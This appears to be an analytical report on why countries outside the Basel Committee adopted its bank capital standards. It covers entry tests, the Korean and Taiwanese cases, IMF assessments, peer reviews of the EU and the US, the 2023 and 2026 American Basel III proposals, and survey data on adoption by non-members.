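| Returned by the Federal Reserve | 6 |
| Still under review | 28 |

None of the 96 applications had ended in a formal refusal, but the test may still have kept some banks out. GAO lists problems with supervision among the reasons for withdrawal, along with changes in strategy or ownership, and a bank that expected to fail may never have applied. Successful applicants that filed before March 1993, when the Federal Reserve changed its procedures, waited 574 days on average, and later ones waited 293. Some of the delay came from applicants who did not understand how much detail they had to provide about supervision in their home countries.

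### Korea and Taiwan

The best evidence that entry tests led to adoption comes from South Korea and Taiwan, which had no part in writing the accord. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, concluded that both adopted it mainly because their regulators worried that foreign markets might close to banks that did not comply. He presents this as a challenge to the view that market forces bring countries into line, because in his account the regulators were influenced more by what other regulators might do than by investors.

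Adopting the accord changed Korea's rules considerably. Before 1988, according to Lee and Lee's *South Korea*, the country required only a minimum amount of paid-in capital, regardless of how risky a bank's assets were. Korea then moved to a ratio based on risk-weighted assets, which its regulators require of all banks engaged in international business. That focus on international business fits Chey's explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the Basel Committee had itself aimed the accord at internationally active banks.

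Taiwanese banks had a lot to lose abroad. In 1995 they had 80 overseas offices, 44 of them branches, mostly in Asia, North America and Europe (Chen 2015). By the end of 2013 they had 293. Taiwan also received 7 of the first 45 approvals under the American Act, more than any other country. We would expect this if adoption helped, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the same applications without adoption.

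Fear of exclusion was enough to change the rules, but it had less effect on what banks did. Chey's doctoral thesis, *Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (2006), covers Japan, Korea and Taiwan from 1988 to 2003. All three met the letter of the accord for most of that time. Chey describes Japan's compliance as cosmetic throughout, meaning that the authorities helped banks to satisfy the rules while letting them avoid the rules' purpose. Korea and Taiwan also complied cosmetically for much of the period, but compliance had more substance in Taiwan in the early 1990s and in Korea from the late 1990s.

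Foreign pressure does not explain this pattern well, since it was present in both the weak years and the better ones. Chey found that substantive compliance needed domestic pressure and authorities able to apply it. Taiwan's regulator had wanted from the start to use the accord to strengthen its banks, which may be why early results were better there than in Korea or Japan. A foreign supervisor reading an application can check fairly easily whether a country has an 8% rule, but it is much harder to check whether the bank has valued its bad loans honestly.

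### The price of lending to a foreign bank

Regulators can also affect a foreign bank that has no wish to open a branch, through the capital they require from those who lend to it. The 1988 accord did this with its lower risk weight for banks in OECD countries. For a loan of 100 lasting more than a year, the lender needed:

- OECD bank: 100 × 20% × 8% = 1.6 of capital
- non-OECD bank: 100 × 100% × 8% = 8 of capital

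Suppose the lender's shareholders expect a 15% return and it can borrow at 5%. The additional 6.4 of capital then costs it 0.64 a year more than borrowed money would, so it has to charge the non-OECD bank about 0.64 percentage points more to earn the same profit. The real difference could be smaller, because a lender that already holds more capital than it needs will be less affected by the requirement, and shareholders may accept a lower return from a bank with more capital.

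A country's banks qualified for the lower risk weight because the country belonged to the OECD group, not because it had adopted the accord. Turkey, an OECD member since the organisation began, qualified from the start regardless of how it supervised its banks. Korean banks qualified when Korea joined the OECD in December 1996. Taiwan has never joined, so long-term loans to its banks kept the 100% weight however faithfully it applied the accord. The rule gave countries a reason to seek OECD membership. It also gave non-OECD banks a reason to borrow for short periods, because loans of up to a year had a 20% weight wherever the borrowing bank was. Basel II later replaced the OECD test with credit ratings.

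The European Union's equivalence decisions come closer to rewarding adoption. Under EU capital rules that took effect in 2014, an EU bank may treat a loan to a foreign bank as a loan to a bank only if the foreign country's regulation and supervision are at least equivalent to the EU's own. Otherwise it must use the risk weights for ordinary companies, which can be higher. For example, suppose an EU bank lent 100 for more than three months to a foreign bank rated in the BBB range, the lowest investment grade. Until the end of 2024, it needed 4 of capital if the borrower's country was equivalent (a 50% weight) and 8 if it was not (100%). Equivalence made no difference for a borrower with a top rating, whose weight was 20% either way. Similarly, if a foreign supervisor gives a low weight to bonds that its government issues in its own currency, EU banks may use that weight only when the country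 is equivalent.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes these decisions country by country and can withdraw them. Its first list, in December 2014, included Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man, none of which has a seat on the Basel Committee. The Commission added Serbia in 2019. The EU's capital rules largely put the Basel standards into law, so a country that has adopted those standards already meets many of the requirements. But the Commission judges the country's rules and supervision against EU law rather than the Basel text.

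Equivalence has limits as an explanation of how the standards spread. It arrived a quarter of a century after the accord, when most of the countries that use Basel I had already adopted it. The saving also goes first to the EU lender, and a bank in Serbia benefits only if lenders compete for its business and pass on some of the saving.

### Reputation with investors and other banks

A country might adopt the Basel standards to make its banks look safer, even if it has no foreign supervisor to satisfy. Beth Simmons developed a theory of this kind of adoption in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001). She begins with a financial centre so dominant that it can set its own rules without much regard for what other countries do. What happens next depends on whether those countries have a reason to copy the new rules, and whether the centre suffers if they don't.

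For bank capital, she thought other countries had a reason to copy the dominant centre's rules, and the centre had a reason to want them to. Once leading banks hold more capital, those that lend to banks or deal with them may start to see a bank with less as a bad risk, which gives its government a reason to follow. The centre cares because the failure of a weak foreign bank can hurt its own banks. Capital standards should therefore spread with less political pressure than rules against money laundering. A country that ignores those rules can attract deposits from people with something to hide, so it has a reason not to copy them, and the dominant centre has to rely on pressure.

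Japanese banks in the 1980s do not fit this theory well, because they could borrow cheaply despite their thin capital. Their unrealised gains on shares may have reassured lenders, or lenders may have assumed that the Japanese government would rescue any large bank. Simmons's mechanism seems more plausible for a little-known bank from a small country, because foreign lenders know little about it besides its capital ratio.

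Daniel Ho's *Compliance and International Soft Law* (2002) tested explanations for the implementation of Basel I across 107 countries. Ho found that a country's political institutions helped explain whether it implemented the accord. Governments facing similar foreign markets could therefore respond differently, which market incentives alone would not explain.

The most detailed evidence on motives comes from an Oxford-led project on Basel II and III. Its researchers studied eleven low- and lower-middle-income jurisdictions in Africa, Asia and Latin America, counting the eight countries of the West African Economic and Monetary Union as one. According to the University of Oxford's *Developing countries navigating global banking standards*, they used archives and interviews with more than two hundred regulators, bankers and other experts, conducted between September 2016 and February 2018.

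*Navigating global banking standards in developing countries* (te Velde, 2019) summarises the results and highlights two motives for adoption. Politicians used adoption to show that their countries were open to foreign investment, sometimes because they hoped to build a regional financial centre. Banks that wanted to expand abroad also supported it, and Nigerian banks championed the standards at home for this reason. Some regulators had come to see the standards as best practice through contact with foreign colleagues, and in some countries the IMF and the World Bank encouraged adoption.

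*Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones 2020) gives an example from outside the eleven jurisdictions. On 19 January 2016, three days after economic sanctions on Iran were lifted, its central bank governor announced that he would move quickly to implement the latest Basel standards. Foreign companies were interested in Iran but saw its banks as a serious weakness. Iranian banks needed foreign banks to lend to them and process their payments, and the governor wanted to reassure those banks before they decided whether to do so. Jones found that a wish to reduce financial risk was rarely the main reason for adoption in the eleven jurisdictions either.

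The foreign banks already operating in these countries played a smaller part than the researchers had expected. Jones found that they usually adapted to local conditions and took much the same position as domestic banks, even though they might have gained from lobbying for Basel rules, which they already followed at home and which their local competitors would find expensive. University of Oxford's *Key findings* likewise describes direct pressure from global banks as weaker than previously assumed, with important exceptions. The influential people were mostly local politicians, regulators and bankers trying to anticipate how foreigners would react.

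*Why do countries implement Basel II?*, a thesis on the second standard's spread, found that a country's decisions depended heavily on those of countries with which it had close connections. This influence delayed adoption as well as encouraging it. A government may look backward if it holds out after all its neighbours have adopted the standard, but if they have adopted only the easy parts, it can do the same without standing out.

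It is much less clear whether adoption impresses investors. They can learn something from it only if adopting is harder for countries that supervise their banks badly than for those that supervise them well, and publishing a regulation is easy for both. According to Jones, many developing countries already required more capital than the Basel minimum, so the main burden of the newer standards was their complexity rather than a higher ratio. Implementing them properly takes skilled supervisors. An investor might reasonably be impressed by a country that has them, but would have to look beyond the announcement to find out whether it does.

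The obvious test is whether banks pay less for foreign loans after their country adopts the standards. A researcher could compare the change in their borrowing costs with the change over the same period for banks in similar countries that had not adopted. This would be hard to do well because governments often adopt Basel standards while also opening their markets to foreign investors or starting an IMF programme, and either could change what their banks pay.

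The Oxford interviews do not provide such a comparison, because they record what regulators, politicians and bankers expected to gain. Ho's study and the statistical work by Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, examine which countries adopt, not what happens to their borrowing costs afterwards. This evidence therefore supports the claim that people expected cheaper borrowing, but not that adoption made borrowing cheaper. That expectation can be enough to make a government adopt the standard, but it is a weaker reason to enforce it after announcing it, especially if enforcement would expose losses in local banks.

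### Where these pressures are weak

An entry test puts little pressure on a country whose banks do not operate abroad. These banks would have to pay for new reporting systems and staff without gaining a foreign branch, so they are likely to oppose adoption, and the smallest and weakest will usually object most. Jones and Zeitz therefore expect less adoption where few banks are active internationally. A bank that expands only into neighbouring countries with simple rules may also never meet a supervisor who asks about Basel. The test is also less effective when a host country wants the foreign bank's business enough to overlook poor supervision in the bank's home country, or when the bank can afford to set up a subsidiary instead of a branch.

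Reputation matters less to a government that does not plan to rely on foreign investors. The Basel standards are designed for banks that choose their borrowers commercially, and they treat state-directed lending as an obstacle to good supervision. A government that directs credit to industries it wants to develop would therefore be adopting standards that conflict with its own policy. Ethiopia, which Te Velde classifies as a case of policy-driven divergence, fits this description. By January 2019 it was the only one of the eleven jurisdictions that had adopted no part of Basel II or III. Politicians and business owners who use banks to lend to their allies also have a reason to resist, because better supervision could expose the loans.

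Many governments have reasons both to adopt the standards and to avoid enforcing them. A country may have an ambitious bank that needs approval abroad, but also weak banks or favoured borrowers that could not survive strict enforcement. It can adopt the standards and leave much of them unenforced, which the political scientist Andrew Walter calls mock compliance. The Oxford researchers placed Angola, Vietnam and Nigeria in this group, even though Nigeria's own banks had campaigned for the standards.

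## How supervisors and international lenders applied pressure

Investors and host supervisors usually judge a country's banks from a distance, so a published 8% rule may be enough to satisfy them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank can look more closely by sending experts to read a supervisor's files and question its staff. The IMF can also make bank reform a condition of a loan. The two institutions had no agreed standard for judging supervisors until 1997, when the Basel Committee wrote one with the help of countries that had no seat on it.

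### Outsiders join the drafting

After BCCI failed, the committee asked host supervisors to keep out foreign banks whose home supervisors could not supervise their worldwide business. A conscientious home supervisor could still fail this test if secrecy laws abroad stopped it from examining its banks' foreign offices. The committee could not change those laws, so it had to work with the countries that had them. The BIS describes a joint working group that included supervisors from outside the G10 and from offshore centres. Its October 1996 report, *The supervision of cross-border banking*, proposed ways to overcome these obstacles, and supervisors from 140 countries later endorsed it.

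The supervisors who met in London in 1979 had accepted a Concordat that twelve countries had finished without them. This time, some supervisors from outside that group had worked on the text before the others endorsed it. The endorsement was still not binding, and the supervisors who gave it had no power to repeal secrecy laws.

Supervisors from outside the committee also helped to write the *Core principles for effective banking supervision*, which the committee published in September 1997. The drafting group included supervisors from Chile, China, the Czech Republic, Hong Kong, Mexico, Russia and Thailand, and nine other countries were closely associated with the work. In 1996 the finance ministers of the G7, the seven largest rich economies, had called for effective supervision in all important financial markets, including those of emerging economies. The document originally had 25 principles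 and now has 29, after several revisions, the latest in April 2024.

The capital accord sets a minimum capital ratio for banks, whereas the Core Principles mostly describe a good supervisor. They cover its legal powers, its independence, how early it should step in when a bank weakens, and what it should expect of the banks it oversees. Only one principle deals mainly with capital. It requires supervisors to set capital rules that reflect the risks banks take, but the Basel minimum is mandatory only for banks that are active internationally. Under the committee's instructions to assessors, a country need not adopt Basel II or III to comply with the Core Principles, and assessors apply those standards only if the country claims to have adopted them.

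On paper, a country with simple capital rules and a competent supervisor can do well under the Core Principles. This weakens any claim that the Principles forced poorer countries to adopt the newer capital standards. The advice governments received may have gone further than the text, since the Oxford researchers found that the IMF and the World Bank encouraged some countries to adopt those standards.

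### How the IMF and the World Bank assess a supervisor

In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, the two institutions started the Financial Sector Assessment Program. They assess developing and emerging economies together, and the IMF assesses rich countries alone. The programme looks at the whole financial system, including how banks would cope with a recession. Many assessments also include a detailed check against the Core Principles, which usually goes like this:

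1. The country's supervisor grades itself on each principle and sends the assessors its laws and regulations.
2. A small team, often experienced supervisors from other countries, visits for two or three weeks. The team reads inspection files and interviews supervisors, bankers and auditors.
3. The assessors compare what they find with a list of essential criteria for each principle and give each principle a grade.
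4. The authorities comment on the draft, and their response goes into the report.
5. The IMF's executive board discusses a summary of the wider assessment. Publication of the summary and the detailed grades depends on the country's consent.

There are four grades, and no overall mark:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The country meets all the essential criteria without significant deficiencies |
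| Largely compliant | There are minor shortcomings, which the authorities seem able and willing to fix |
| Materially non-compliant | There are severe shortcomings despite formal rules, or supervision has clearly not worked in practice |
| Non-compliant | The country has done nothing substantial to apply the principle |

Suppose a country's law lets the supervisor close a bank that falls below the minimum ratio. The assessors find in the files that a bank owned by a minister's family has been below it for three years and that the supervisor has only written letters. They can give a low grade even though the law is sound.

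The assessors depend heavily on the files the supervisor shows them, and a short visit leaves little time to check how banks value their loans. A government can also refuse to publish bad grades, although investors may then assume the grades were bad.

At first, countries could decline to be assessed. The United States did not complete its first assessment until 2010, and China did not until 2011. In 2010 the IMF made regular assessments of financial stability mandatory for countries with the most important financial systems, but these assessments do not have to include grades against the Core Principles.

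### When a loan condition follows

A low grade has no automatic consequence. Fixing the underlying weakness can become a loan condition only if the country borrows from the IMF and the IMF considers the weakness critical to the success of the programme it is financing. The IMF pays out a loan in instalments and reviews the government's progress along the way. It can insist on certain measures, such as a new banking law, before it pays. Other measures are benchmarks, and missing one does not automatically stop payment, but the board takes it into account. An earlier assessment gives the IMF's negotiators a ready list of reforms.

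South Korea shows how strong this pressure can be, though its case came before the assessment programme. In December 1997 it was running out of foreign currency and agreed to borrow about $21 billion from the IMF. Its promises in return included a timetable for all its banks to meet the Basel capital standard. Korea had adopted the 8% rule years earlier, so the IMF was asking it to apply a rule it already had.

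The timing fits the improvement in Korean compliance that Chey dates to the late 1990s. But the crisis also discredited the old way of running banks and gave a new government its own reasons to reform them. Foreign and domestic pressure arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The IMF's leverage was also temporary, since Korea had repaid the loan by August 2001.

The founding members of the Basel Committee have not needed an IMF loan since the 1970s. Loan conditions have therefore applied to countries outside the group that wrote the standards, mainly those in crisis. A non-member with plenty of foreign currency could ignore the IMF's advice with few immediate consequences.

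### Regional groups and training

Most supervisors outside the Basel Committee had more regular contact with one another than with the IMF. Regional bodies such as the Association of Supervisors of Banks of the Americas let small agencies compare rules and problems. They also let the committee circulate drafts and hear comments without inviting every country to Basel. These groups do not always speed up adoption, since supervisors may also copy their neighbours' delays.

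In 1998 the BIS and the committee set up the Financial Stability Institute, which has trained supervisors from around the world through seminars and, later, online courses. This training is valuable to small agencies because the newer Basel standards are so complicated. It also teaches supervisors to treat the committee's methods as normal, which may help explain why some regulators in the Oxford study regarded the standards as best practice. Training can influence supervisors without threats, but it does not give them the political backing to act against a well-connected bank. Trained staff may also leave for better-paid jobs at the banks they used to inspect.

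### How members review one another

For most of its history, the committee had no regular outside check on its members. In September 1993, for instance, the committee itself stated that the G10 countries' internationally active banks were meeting the 1988 minimum. According to the BIS's history, the present system, the two-part Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), dates from January 2012, when the governors and heads of supervision endorsed it.

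One part tracks whether members adopt the standards on time. Members tell the committee which standards they have put into their rules and when those rules take effect, and the committee publishes the answers on a colour-coded dashboard. The dashboard shows which members are late, but not how closely their rules follow the Basel text.

The other part checks consistency through peer review. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) shows how this worked for the European Union. Mark Zelmer of Canada's bank supervisor led a team with experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. They compared the Basel standards with EU law and with the rules of the nine EU countries that then had seats on the committee. Where they found a difference, the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, calculated how much it changed the capital ratios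 of a sample of internationally active banks. The reviewers graded each of 14 components and then the EU's rules as a whole. The committee published the EU's reply with the report.

The reviewers disregarded rules stricter than Basel, so an EU rule that required more capital in one area could not make up for a lenient rule elsewhere, even though a bank subject to both might hold more capital overall. This follows from treating Basel as a minimum, but a low grade therefore does not prove that a country's banks are thinly capitalised. The reviewers noted that most major EU banks held capital well above the Basel minimum.

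RCAP grades have the same four names as Core Principles grades but cover less. An IMF team assesses whether a supervisor uses its powers, while an RCAP team mainly compares a country's written rules with the Basel standards, so Japan's cosmetic compliance in the 1990s might have passed an RCAP review.

### The grades of December 2014

The Basel Committee published its reviews of the EU and the United States on 5 December 2014. The American figures below come from its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*, and the overall American grade comes from *The European Union Is the Global Laggard on Basel III* (Véron, 2014).

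| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Components graded | 14 | 13 |
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The two American components with the low grade were securitisation, in which banks package loans and sell them to investors, and the standard formula for market risk.

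The EU's worst grade was for derivatives. When a company starts to look less able to pay, a bank's derivative contract with it loses value, even before any default. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this risk, called credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk, but EU law exempted contracts with several kinds of customer.

The reviewers graded one component, the use of internal models for loans and bonds, as materially non-compliant. Banks that used such models could permanently exclude some assets from them, including government bonds, and apply the standard risk weights instead. A model would normally assign some risk to the bonds of a heavily indebted government, while the standard weight could be zero. The reviewers also objected that EU law cut the capital required for loans to small firms by about a quarter.

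The EU accepted that the CVA exemptions were a material deviation, but replied that changing the law was hard to justify when the committee was about to revise the CVA standard. It disputed some other findings, including one about mortgages. If a family borrowed 90 to buy a house worth 100, EU law let the bank apply a low risk weight to the first 80 and a higher one to the remaining 10. The reviewers thought the Basel text allowed the low weight only if it applied to the whole loan.

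The committee later moved towards the EU's position on mortgages and small firms. Its final Basel III standard of 2017 allowed supervisors to split mortgages in a similar way and lowered the standard weight for many small firms from 100% to 85%. The EU may have influenced these changes, or the committee's members may have decided that the older rules were too crude. Either way, the review did not make the EU conform to the text it had been judged against.

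### What members corrected before publication

Other members received better grades. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014), the committee had already found Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada compliant in reports published between March 2013 and June 2014. BIS reports that many jurisdictions took steps to bring their rules closer to the Basel text during their reviews, so a compliant grade does not mean that the reviewers found nothing wrong.

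This is the clearest evidence that peer review changes rules. A supervisor that can rewrite its own regulations has a simple reason to fix the faults its foreign colleagues find before the report comes out, because it can still get a better grade. This was harder for the EU. The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reported the view of Fitch, a credit rating agency, that fixing all the major problems would mean amending the EU's capital regulation. An amendment needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments, some of which had wanted the exemptions.

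The committee had also warned the EU early, in a preliminary review of the EU's draft rules published in October 2012. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* described the review as unusually blunt. The committee found the drafts materially non-compliant on the quality of capital and on assets such as low-rated government debt. By 2014 the definition of capital had improved to largely compliant, but the internal models component, with its exemption for government bonds, was still materially non-compliant. The warning may have helped improve the definition of capital, though drafts also change for other reasons as they pass through a legislature.

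A poor grade carries no penalty. Members whose rules deviated from the Basel standards reported on their own follow-up, and the Basel Committee lists such reports from the EU up to March 2019. The Committee sent a second team to check Japan's capital rules in 2016 but has not regraded the EU's.

### The final Basel III standards

Members agreed on the last parts of Basel III in 2017 and later set 1 January 2023 as the date for applying them, with five years to phase in some elements. By 30 September 2026, three quarters of the members had published all the rules, and 47% had completed implementation. These figures exclude Russia, which has not updated its information since September 2021.

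The revised standards for credit risk and operational risk (losses from fraud, errors and failed systems) were in force in around 85% of members, as was the output floor, the 2017 limit on internal models. The credit valuation adjustment (CVA) standard was in force in nearly 70%, and the market risk standard in more than 40%. The committee expects implementation to be nearly complete by the first half of 2027.

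Percentages of members can overstate progress because they give the United States and Saudi Arabia equal weight. In 2014, eight of the thirty banks whose failure would most damage the world's financial system were American, and the United States was among the members without final rules.

The EU applied most of the package from January 2025 but twice postponed the market risk rules, eventually to January 2027. Britain postponed its start date in stages, from January 2025 to January 2027. Both cited uncertainty about what the United States would do. The market risk rules are probably the hardest part to adopt alone, because a bank can move a trading desk from Frankfurt or London to New York more easily than a mortgage business. The 1988 accord was meant to remove this same fear of losing business.

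### The American proposals of 2023 and 2026

American regulators first proposed rules to implement the final Basel standards in July 2023. The proposal covered every bank with at least $100 billion of assets and went beyond the standards in places. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) cites an official estimate that it would have raised capital requirements for the affected banking groups by 16%. Mondaq (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to opposition from Congress, the banking industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by an estimated 9%, but the agencies never issued it.

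On 19 March 2026 regulators tried again under Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to publish the new proposals, with Barr voting against. The board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, approved them unanimously.

News reports often give a single figure for the effect on the largest banks, a cut of about 5%, but that figure covers much more than Basel III. It includes two American requirements that come on top of the Basel minimum. One is a surcharge for the biggest and most connected banks, which the committee also requires but the United States calculates more strictly. The other depends on an annual stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates each bank's losses in an imagined recession. Aiken, Barger and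 colleagues (2026), in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, a staff memo to the board, separate the effects:

| What the estimate covers | Change for the largest, most international banks |
|---|---|
| Basel III proposal alone | +1.4% |
| Basel III and the surcharge | −2.4% |
| Basel III, the surcharge and the stress-test changes | −4.8% |
| All of these and the 2025 change to the leverage ratio | −6.0% |

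The first three figures are for common equity tier 1, the strictest category of capital, which consists mainly of shareholders' equity. The last is for tier 1 as a whole. The leverage ratio does not use risk weights. The staff estimated a cut of 3.0% for other large banks, or 5.2% with the stress-test changes. For banks with less than $100 billion of assets, they estimated 7.8%.

The Basel proposal would therefore slightly raise requirements for the largest banks, while most of the relief comes from changes to the American additions. The stress test already covered trading losses and operational risk. Because the Basel proposal adds capital for both, the staff reduced them in the test to avoid counting the same risks twice.

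Barr thought the Basel part was also too weak. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), he counted more than 20 material deviations below the international standard and warned of a race to the bottom. For example, he objected that the American proposal dropped the output floor for market risk and used the standard formula as a ceiling. Basel III sets the floor at 72.5% of the result from standard formulas. Suppose the formulas require capital of 100 for a trading portfolio and the bank's own model gives 60. If the floor applied to this portfolio alone, the bank would need 72.5 instead of 60.

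The staff told the same meeting that the proposal as a whole would still require more capital than Basel does. Both claims can be true, because the proposal would also stop the largest banks from using internal models for credit risk. Bowman called this change the proposal's biggest departure from Basel and said it raises those banks' requirements. An RCAP team would count the items on Barr's list against the United States but give it no credit for this change.

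By early December 2026 the United States still had no final rule on the Basel package. The Federal Reserve's board had completed its stress-test changes on 30 September, again by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). In November the Federal Reserve asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over Bowman's alleged private meetings with bank chiefs, arguing that the capital rules were still pending (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the board to vote on the rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

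Even a final vote may not settle when banks have to comply, because the March proposal set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). Banks were still asking for changes, though bank executives and lawyers no longer expected major ones. Banks objected to holding capital against 10% of unused credit lines that they can cancel at any time (Portfolio, *Lazít a Fed*, 2026). The regulators replied that banks might not cancel them in a crisis.

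### Does peer review change what members do?

On an optimistic reading, the RCAP slows backsliding. Members agree to a standard after a crisis, when voters are angry with banks, and then face years of lobbying to loosen it. A review makes each retreat visible to the people whose cooperation a supervisor needs on other matters. Members' corrections during their reviews support this reading, as does the improvement in the EU's definition of capital. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because every member was due for review, which leaves no comparison group. Some members might have fixed the same faults anyway.

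A more sceptical reading is that the reviews mostly document decisions that powerful members have already made. The EU kept its CVA exemptions after receiving the lowest possible grade for that component. The United States let the 2023 deadline pass despite the dashboard. Bowman said at the March meeting that if the committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part in it. The same threat from a small member would have less effect, because the committee would lose little if that member left.

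Power alone does not explain the grades, however, since China had a very large banking system and received the top grade in 2013. Domestic politics seems to matter at least as much. The EU's most serious deviations protected particular borrowers or governments and were written into legislation, so the officials who dealt with the reviewers could not remove them. The American proposal of 2023 failed at home, where banks and members of Congress had far more influence than foreign supervisors. Peer review probably works best on technical faults that a supervisor can correct alone.

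The Basel text can also affect a debate before any review takes place. Bowman defended her proposals partly by saying they would bring the United States closer to meeting its 2017 commitment. Another governor, Lisa Cook, said that taking part in international standard-setting helped American banks compete on a level playing field. Barr argued that adopting the standards would reassure foreign regulators about American banks, which matters for the entry tests those banks face abroad. None of them was responding to an RCAP report, and Barr had counted the deviations himself while the rules were still a proposal.

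The Basel Committee's timetable appears to schedule its reviews of how the EU and the United States have applied the new risk-weighting rules for the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the deadline. By then, banks will have built their systems around the national rules, and changing those rules will be more expensive than it would have been when they were drafts.

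## What non-members adopted and whether banks became safer

By 2005, more than 120 countries were applying Basel I, according to a World Bank paper that Jones and Zeitz cite. Basel I was about 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300, and Basel III more than 600. Many countries outside the committee adopted parts of the two later standards, but few adopted either in full.

### The 2015 survey

The Financial Stability Institute, the BIS body that trains supervisors, surveyed jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee every year from 2012 to 2015. Jones and Zeitz divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight, and used the survey answers to work out which components each of 100 jurisdictions had adopted. They counted a component as adopted once the regulator had published a final rule.

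| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 10 | 8 |
| Jurisdictions with at least one | 71 | 41 |
| Jurisdictions with none | 29 | 59 |
| Average number, all 100 jurisdictions | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| Average number, adopters only | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Jones and Zeitz call this adoption shallow and highly selective. But a country can adopt a complete version of Basel II and score only five out of ten. Three of the ten components are alternative ways to measure credit risk, three are for operational risk and two are for market risk. A complete version needs only one method for each risk, plus the rules on supervisory review and public disclosure.

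The average adopter also scored five, but many versions were incomplete. Some adopters allowed several methods for the same risk and left other risks out. Only 39 of the 71 had taken something from all three parts of the standard (minimum capital, supervisory review and disclosure). Rules for credit risk were in force or published in 59 jurisdictions, and rules for market risk in 38. Nineteen let banks use internal models for at least one risk, a number that had not grown since 2010.

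Basel III was only a few years old in 2015, so low adoption is less surprising. Of the 41 adopters, 34 had its stricter definition of capital and 24 had its conservation buffer, which is extra capital equal to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets that banks build up in good times. A bank that dips into the buffer must limit what it pays to shareholders and staff. The liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, was in place in 21, and the leverage ratio in only 13. Only Liechtenstein had the surcharge for banks important to the global financial system, but almost no country outside the committee is home to such a bank.

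Adoption also varied by region. All 12 jurisdictions in the Middle East and North Africa had adopted at least some of Basel II, compared with 13 of 28 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Many of the African adopters were close to South Africa, the continent's only committee member.

### The 2018 survey and what it can be compared with

Hohl, Sison and colleagues (2018), in *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions*, surveyed non-members again in May 2018. All 100 had some rule that tied capital to risk. The survey team assigned each jurisdiction to the standard that its rules most resembled:

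| Region | Basel I | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Americas | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 31 |
| Middle East | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 60 |

The counts of Basel III adopters, 41 jurisdictions in 2015 and 60 in 2018, are based on different criteria. The 2015 count included any jurisdiction that had at least one component of Basel III. To be counted in 2018, a jurisdiction needed Basel III's definition of capital, its minimum ratios and at least two of the Basel II methods for measuring risk. At most 34 of the 2015 respondents could have met the 2018 criteria, because only 34 had the definition of capital. Adoption may therefore have grown faster than the totals suggest, but the growth can't be calculated from these surveys because they covered different sets of 100 countries.

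The 2018 total also depends heavily on Europe. Of the 33 European jurisdictions, 23 followed EU legislation, so the total counts one EU decision 23 times. Outside Europe, 29 of 67 jurisdictions were in the Basel III group.

Both surveys relied on regulators to describe their own rules. No outsider systematically checked the 2015 answers, though a spot check of national laws found them generally accurate. Hohl and colleagues also read published laws and regulations. A larger problem is that regulators with something to report may be more likely to reply, which would make adoption look more common than it is. The early years in Jones and Zeitz's data are even less certain because the researchers built the series back to 2004 from dates regulators gave in the later surveys, according to the data's catalogue entry, *Global Adoption of Basel Standards, 2004-2015*.

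The World Bank and Basel Committee's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021) reports a newer survey, from 2020. The survey cannot be used to extend the count, because only 90 of the 179 jurisdictions that received the questionnaire gave usable answers, and some of those were committee members. More than 80% of the 90 used an adapted version of the standards for at least part of their financial system.

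### Which countries adopted more

Jones and Zeitz then tested which kinds of country adopted more components. For Basel II they used 2008, the last year before the committee enlarged, when they had data on 115 non-members. For Basel III they used the 100 jurisdictions of 2015. Many poorer countries lacked data, so putting every characteristic into one test would have left very few countries to compare. They therefore tested one or a few at a time, always allowing for the size of the country's credit market:

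components adopted = a + b × (private credit as % of GDP) + c × (characteristic)

Here *c* is the difference in adoption that goes with the characteristic among countries with similar amounts of credit. The Basel III tests also allow for how much of Basel II a country had adopted. The main results were:

| Difference between two countries | Basel II components | Basel III components |
|---|---|---|
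| Private credit higher by 39% of GDP | about +2 | +0.31 |
| At least one domestic bank operates abroad | +1.15 | +0.76 |
| Regulatory quality higher by 0.7 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5 | about +1 | no clear difference |
| Stock market larger by 131% of GDP | +1.31 | no clear difference |
| Larger share of assets held by foreign banks | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Banks already hold more capital | no clear difference | no clear difference |
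| More supervisors per bank | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The result for banks operating abroad fits the history of Korea and Taiwan, where regulators feared that foreign markets would close to their banks. According to the Oxford interviews, foreign banks rarely pushed for Basel rules, which is consistent with the lack of a result for them.

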